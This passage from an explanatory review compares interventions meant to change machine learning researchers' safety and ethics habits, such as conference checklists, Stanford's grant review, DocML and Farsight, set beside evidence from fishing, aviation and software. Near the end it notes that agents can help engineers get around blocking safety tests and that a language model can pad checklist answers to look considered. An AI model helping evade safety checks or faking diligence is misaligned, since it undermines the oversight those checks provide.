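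Some of the increase would probably have happened without the policy. ICML, another leading conference, reached 67% in the same year with a different policy. When authors said at submission that they had provided code, reviewers confirmed it for only 71.5% of the papers. Pineau and colleagues, who helped to run the programme, acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence that it improved the papers.

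Still, a large group of researchers started sharing their code within about a year, without being forced to. Sharing code takes some work, but the author has already written it and benefits from releasing it. Papers with code received higher scores from reviewers, although better papers may simply be more likely to come with code. Authors from industry tended to withhold their code until the conference had accepted the paper, which protected them from rivals for a few months.

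Releasing code is not usually a safety practice, and it may be dangerous if the model could help an attacker. Writing a paragraph about harm also benefits a paper's author much less than releasing code does. Industry researchers told Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, that they worried describing a harm would make reviewers less likely to accept their paper.

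### No review, no money

Conferences ask about harm when the research is finished and hard to change. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review does so at the start. Researchers who apply to a large AI grant programme describe the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how their design will reduce them. A panel from fields such as computer science, philosophy, medicine and sociology responds, and the programme releases no money until the review is complete.

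Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year, in which the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for further work on all six large grants and ten of the 35 small ones. One team planned to detect stress in people at work, which an employer could use for surveillance. In its statement, the team promised to take privacy seriously but proposed nothing specific. After a discussion with the panel, it agreed that every paper from the project would explain the design's privacy protections. Another team, building an AI tutor, committed to designing it for classrooms with a teacher present, so that schools would have less reason to replace teachers with it.

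Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, which Schwartz would call denying the need. The organisers responded by changing the form so that applicants also had to say what they would do about each risk.

Of the 35 researchers leading small grants, 23 answered a survey, and 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design. *Ethics and society review*, the published version, puts the plausible range at 37% to 77% because so few people answered. Every respondent was willing to go through the review again. The organisers had not measured anyone's habits beforehand, and a few applicants had chosen the programme because of the review. Bernstein and colleagues planned to use annual grant reports to check on the projects, but the results cover only what the teams promised, not whether they did it.

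The panel eventually supported every project, so it never had to recommend withholding money. The review probably got better results because it combined early timing, money at stake and a person who read the answer and replied. In 2020, NeurIPS offered none of these to its authors, except the few whose papers went to the ethics advisers. The Stanford review has also lasted, and Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* lists the review's recommendations among the criteria for choosing projects.

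### Checklists and prompts at work

Inside companies, researchers have mostly tested whether people like a tool. Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). The practitioners described fairness work as improvised and dependent on a few passionate colleagues. They thought a checklist could give those colleagues some backing if it fitted the team's existing routine and the company's culture supported it.

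The designers had in mind the aviation checklists of the 1980s, many of which were written by aircraft manufacturers and seldom adapted by airlines. Crews skipped or merged items that seemed redundant, sometimes with disastrous results. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues later studied how teams might adapt the fairness checklist to their own product, because general-purpose guidance is often not specific enough to use. Neither project measured whether teams with a checklist built fairer systems.

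In a week-long study, Deng and colleagues gave 15 research interns at a large American technology company a form with questions about who might use or suffer from their research, how accidental or malicious misuse could cause harm, and what they could do about it. Filling it in took 81 minutes on average. Twelve interns agreed that the form had convinced them, or convinced them further, to consider the possible harms of their work. One, who had assumed that a tool for blind people could do no harm, found several unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

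All 15 interns said they would recommend the form to other researchers, but only seven said they would use it again, and nobody checked whether those seven did. The main complaint was the form's length. One intern said they would fill it in if the team was going to discuss it in a meeting, but perhaps not voluntarily alongside other work.

Shorter prompts interrupt people less. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) introduced DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. It prompts them to fill in a model card as they work, especially the parts on ethics. In a laboratory study with 16 people, those who used it considered ethical concerns more deliberately. Farsight (Zijie Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows developers news reports about AI failures in similar applications while they write instructions for a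 language model. It also suggests people whom the new application might harm. In a study with 42 people, users were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight.

Both tools reach people while they can still change the design, which is also when programmers respond best to warnings about faults in their code. But noticing a harm in a laboratory doesn't show that someone would fix it under a deadline. Tests in working companies are hard to arrange. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* presents an ethics guide that follows the stages of software development, and reports that a survey about the guide, emailed to 40 self-driving car companies, received nine responses.

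### Conversations about risk

In 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about risks from advanced AI and discussed the main arguments with them. In a follow-up about six months later, 51% of respondents said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. This is one of the few results on AI risk that covers behaviour, but it relies on people's memory of why they did something, and a new action could be as small as reading a paper. The study also had no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been interviewed. The effect on beliefs looks larger than in Field's experiment, where reading a short warning made no clear difference, perhaps because an interviewer can answer objections.

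A public lecture can also shift beliefs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe rose from about 50% to 57%. Nine of the 15 who knew little about the subject raised their estimate, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. The audience had chosen to attend, may have included few engineers, and took the second survey immediately after the talk. The result gives employers some reason to expect a lecture to have less effect on engineers who already know the arguments.

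*The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, 2025) describes a discussion held without a lecturer at a Dutch bank. Seven employees, four of them data scientists, spent two and a half hours examining one colleague's experience with a customer whose account had been frozen by an automated system. The customer had an Arabic surname and had given money to an Islamic foundation. The colleague found her explanation plausible and consulted a manager, but still had to transfer her to the anti-terrorism department. The customer turned out to have done nothing wrong.

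Participants imagined themselves in the colleague's place, disagreed about how much empathy such decisions need, and agreed that the central issue was protecting human dignity. Wilders and colleagues conclude that the method strengthens virtues such as the courage to raise concerns. Their evidence is the minutes of a single session, and they did not measure anyone's work before or after it. The case also suggests a limit to the method, because the employee had already noticed the problem and raised it, but there was no way to override the system.

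Gavornik and Podroužek run workshops in which developers identify the risks of their own systems. In *Fostering Ethical Sensitivity in AI Practitioners Through Ethics-based Assessment*, they call for consistent ways to measure what such workshops achieve. So far, organisers mostly learn whether participants found them worthwhile.

### What new laws have changed

Evidence on legal duties mostly concerns companies. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no report is ignoring the law or isn't subject to it.

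There seems to be no good evidence comparing engineers' routines before and after a law took effect, even for the EU's AI Act. The closest evidence is from Baldwin and colleagues, who found that Europeans paid more attention to privacy, but Europeans may have cared more about it even before they had a data protection law.

### Three fields side by side

The table sets the strongest results from conservation and engineering beside the closest attempts in machine learning.

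| Type of intervention | Best evidence in conservation or engineering | Nearest equivalent in machine learning | Evidence in machine learning | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and persuasion | Wildlife managers changed their stated plans after reading research summaries | Gates's interviews | 51% reported lasting changes in belief, 15% a new action at work | The managers already agreed about the harm |
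| Voluntary standard | Few shrimpers fitted turtle excluders by choice | Code sharing at NeurIPS | From under 50% of accepted papers to 74% in a year | Sharing code benefits the author, while the device could cost a shrimper part of the catch |
| Feedback on a person's own record | Airline captains improved by eight points on one of three practices in a randomised trial | Regular figures on how often an engineer tests | No known trial | AI companies hold the records |
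| Checklist | Fewer deaths in eight volunteer hospitals, no clear change across Ontario | Conference checklists | 53% of main-track authors at EMNLP dismissed the question on risks | Nobody has measured the harm prevented |
| Prompt during the work | Facebook's developers fixed over 70% of faults reported in code review and almost none from separate lists | DocML and Farsight | More attention to harms in two small laboratory studies | Programmers can usually check whether a fault is real |
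| Compulsory rule | Over 90% compliance with turtle excluders in the Gulf, after decades of enforcement | Stanford's review; New York's audit law | 58% of surveyed researchers reported an influence on design; 18 of 391 employers posted an audit | An inspector can measure a net |
| Default or redesign | Memory errors fell from 76% to under 20% of Android's vulnerabilities | Tests that run automatically and block a release | No known outcome study | A compiler has an exact definition of the fault |

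The interventions with the best record elsewhere are the ones researchers have tested least on machine learning practitioners. Studying feedback and automatic tests requires access to a company's systems, whereas a researcher can organise a workshop or download a conference's checklists without it. The gaps in the table are therefore not evidence that feedback and defaults would fail.

### Harm that the engineer never sees

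An engineer seldom learns whether a safety test prevented anything, whereas a shrimper can see a drowned turtle in the net and an airline knows how much fuel each flight used. If skipping a test leads to visible harm once in every 500 releases, an engineer who ships ten untested versions a year for five years has about a 90% chance of never seeing any (0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90). Like Zohar's workers without earplugs, she will probably conclude that the precaution is unnecessary.

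Rare harms also make interventions hard to evaluate. To have an 80% chance of showing that a new routine halved such harms, researchers would need about 23,500 releases in each of two groups. They would need only about 350 in each to show that it had raised the share of releases tested from 30% to 40%, assuming each release is independent of the others. Trials will therefore have to measure what engineers do, as the airline study did. Such measurements are useful only if other evidence shows that the practice prevents harm.

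Some harms are disputed as well as rare. AI researchers disagree about whether losing control of advanced systems is a serious danger, so a summary of how to prevent it will not persuade some of them to act. Wildlife managers, by contrast, already wanted to protect nests before they read that a method does so. Providing information should work better for harms that few people dispute, such as a medical chatbot recommending a fatal dose.

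### Methods that go out of date

Turtle excluders have worked on the same principle since the early 1980s, but a machine learning test can lose its value within months if every new model passes it. DocML has become dated for a different reason. Its reminders are meant for people writing code in a notebook, and AI agents now write much of the code at the leading companies.

A habit or training course tied to one method will therefore lose its value sooner than it would in fishing or aviation. Defaults also become obsolete, and an outdated test can run for years while everybody assumes it protects them. But one team can replace an automatic test for the whole company at once, whereas retraining several hundred engineers takes much longer. An employer that relies on defaults needs to assign somebody to update them.

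### Competition and bargaining power

American shrimpers had less reason to fear foreign competitors once Congress required imported shrimp to meet a similar standard. A conference can protect its authors in a similar way, because everyone who submits a paper faces the same rules. An AI company that delays its releases for more testing has no such protection unless a law or an agreement binds its competitors, although everyday practices that take little effort hardly need that protection.

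Skilled AI staff also have more influence over their employers than most of the workers in these comparisons. The pilots relied on strong unions, but experienced AI researchers can often get what they want individually because they are hard to replace and rivals want to hire them. So persuading a few respected engineers might achieve more than the weak average effects of persuasion suggest, if those engineers then change the routine for everybody, as the volunteers whom Rakova and colleagues described did. This influence depends on personal circumstances, though, and may shrink as AI agents take over more of the work.

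### Defaults in shared code

Most changes to a company's software pass through a shared repository, where automatic checks can run before anyone merges them. Farmers and shrimpers have nothing like this, and the difference is the strongest reason to expect defaults to transfer well to machine learning engineers. A safety test run before merging applies to every engineer and agent, whatever the engineers believe, much as OpenAI's restrictions of July 2026 applied to its research teams.

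The Android result is still an optimistic guide to machine learning, because nobody can define a harmful answer as exactly as a memory error. If a test blocks too many harmless releases, engineers will look for ways around it, which agents can help them find quickly.

Agents also weaken any intervention that relies on written answers. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for checklist explanations, but they also describe ConfReady, a tool that already drafts such answers for authors. A language model can turn "not applicable" into a thoughtful-looking paragraph in seconds, even if the author never considered the question. Stanford's panel, by contrast, can ask a follow-up question and insist on a change to the design.
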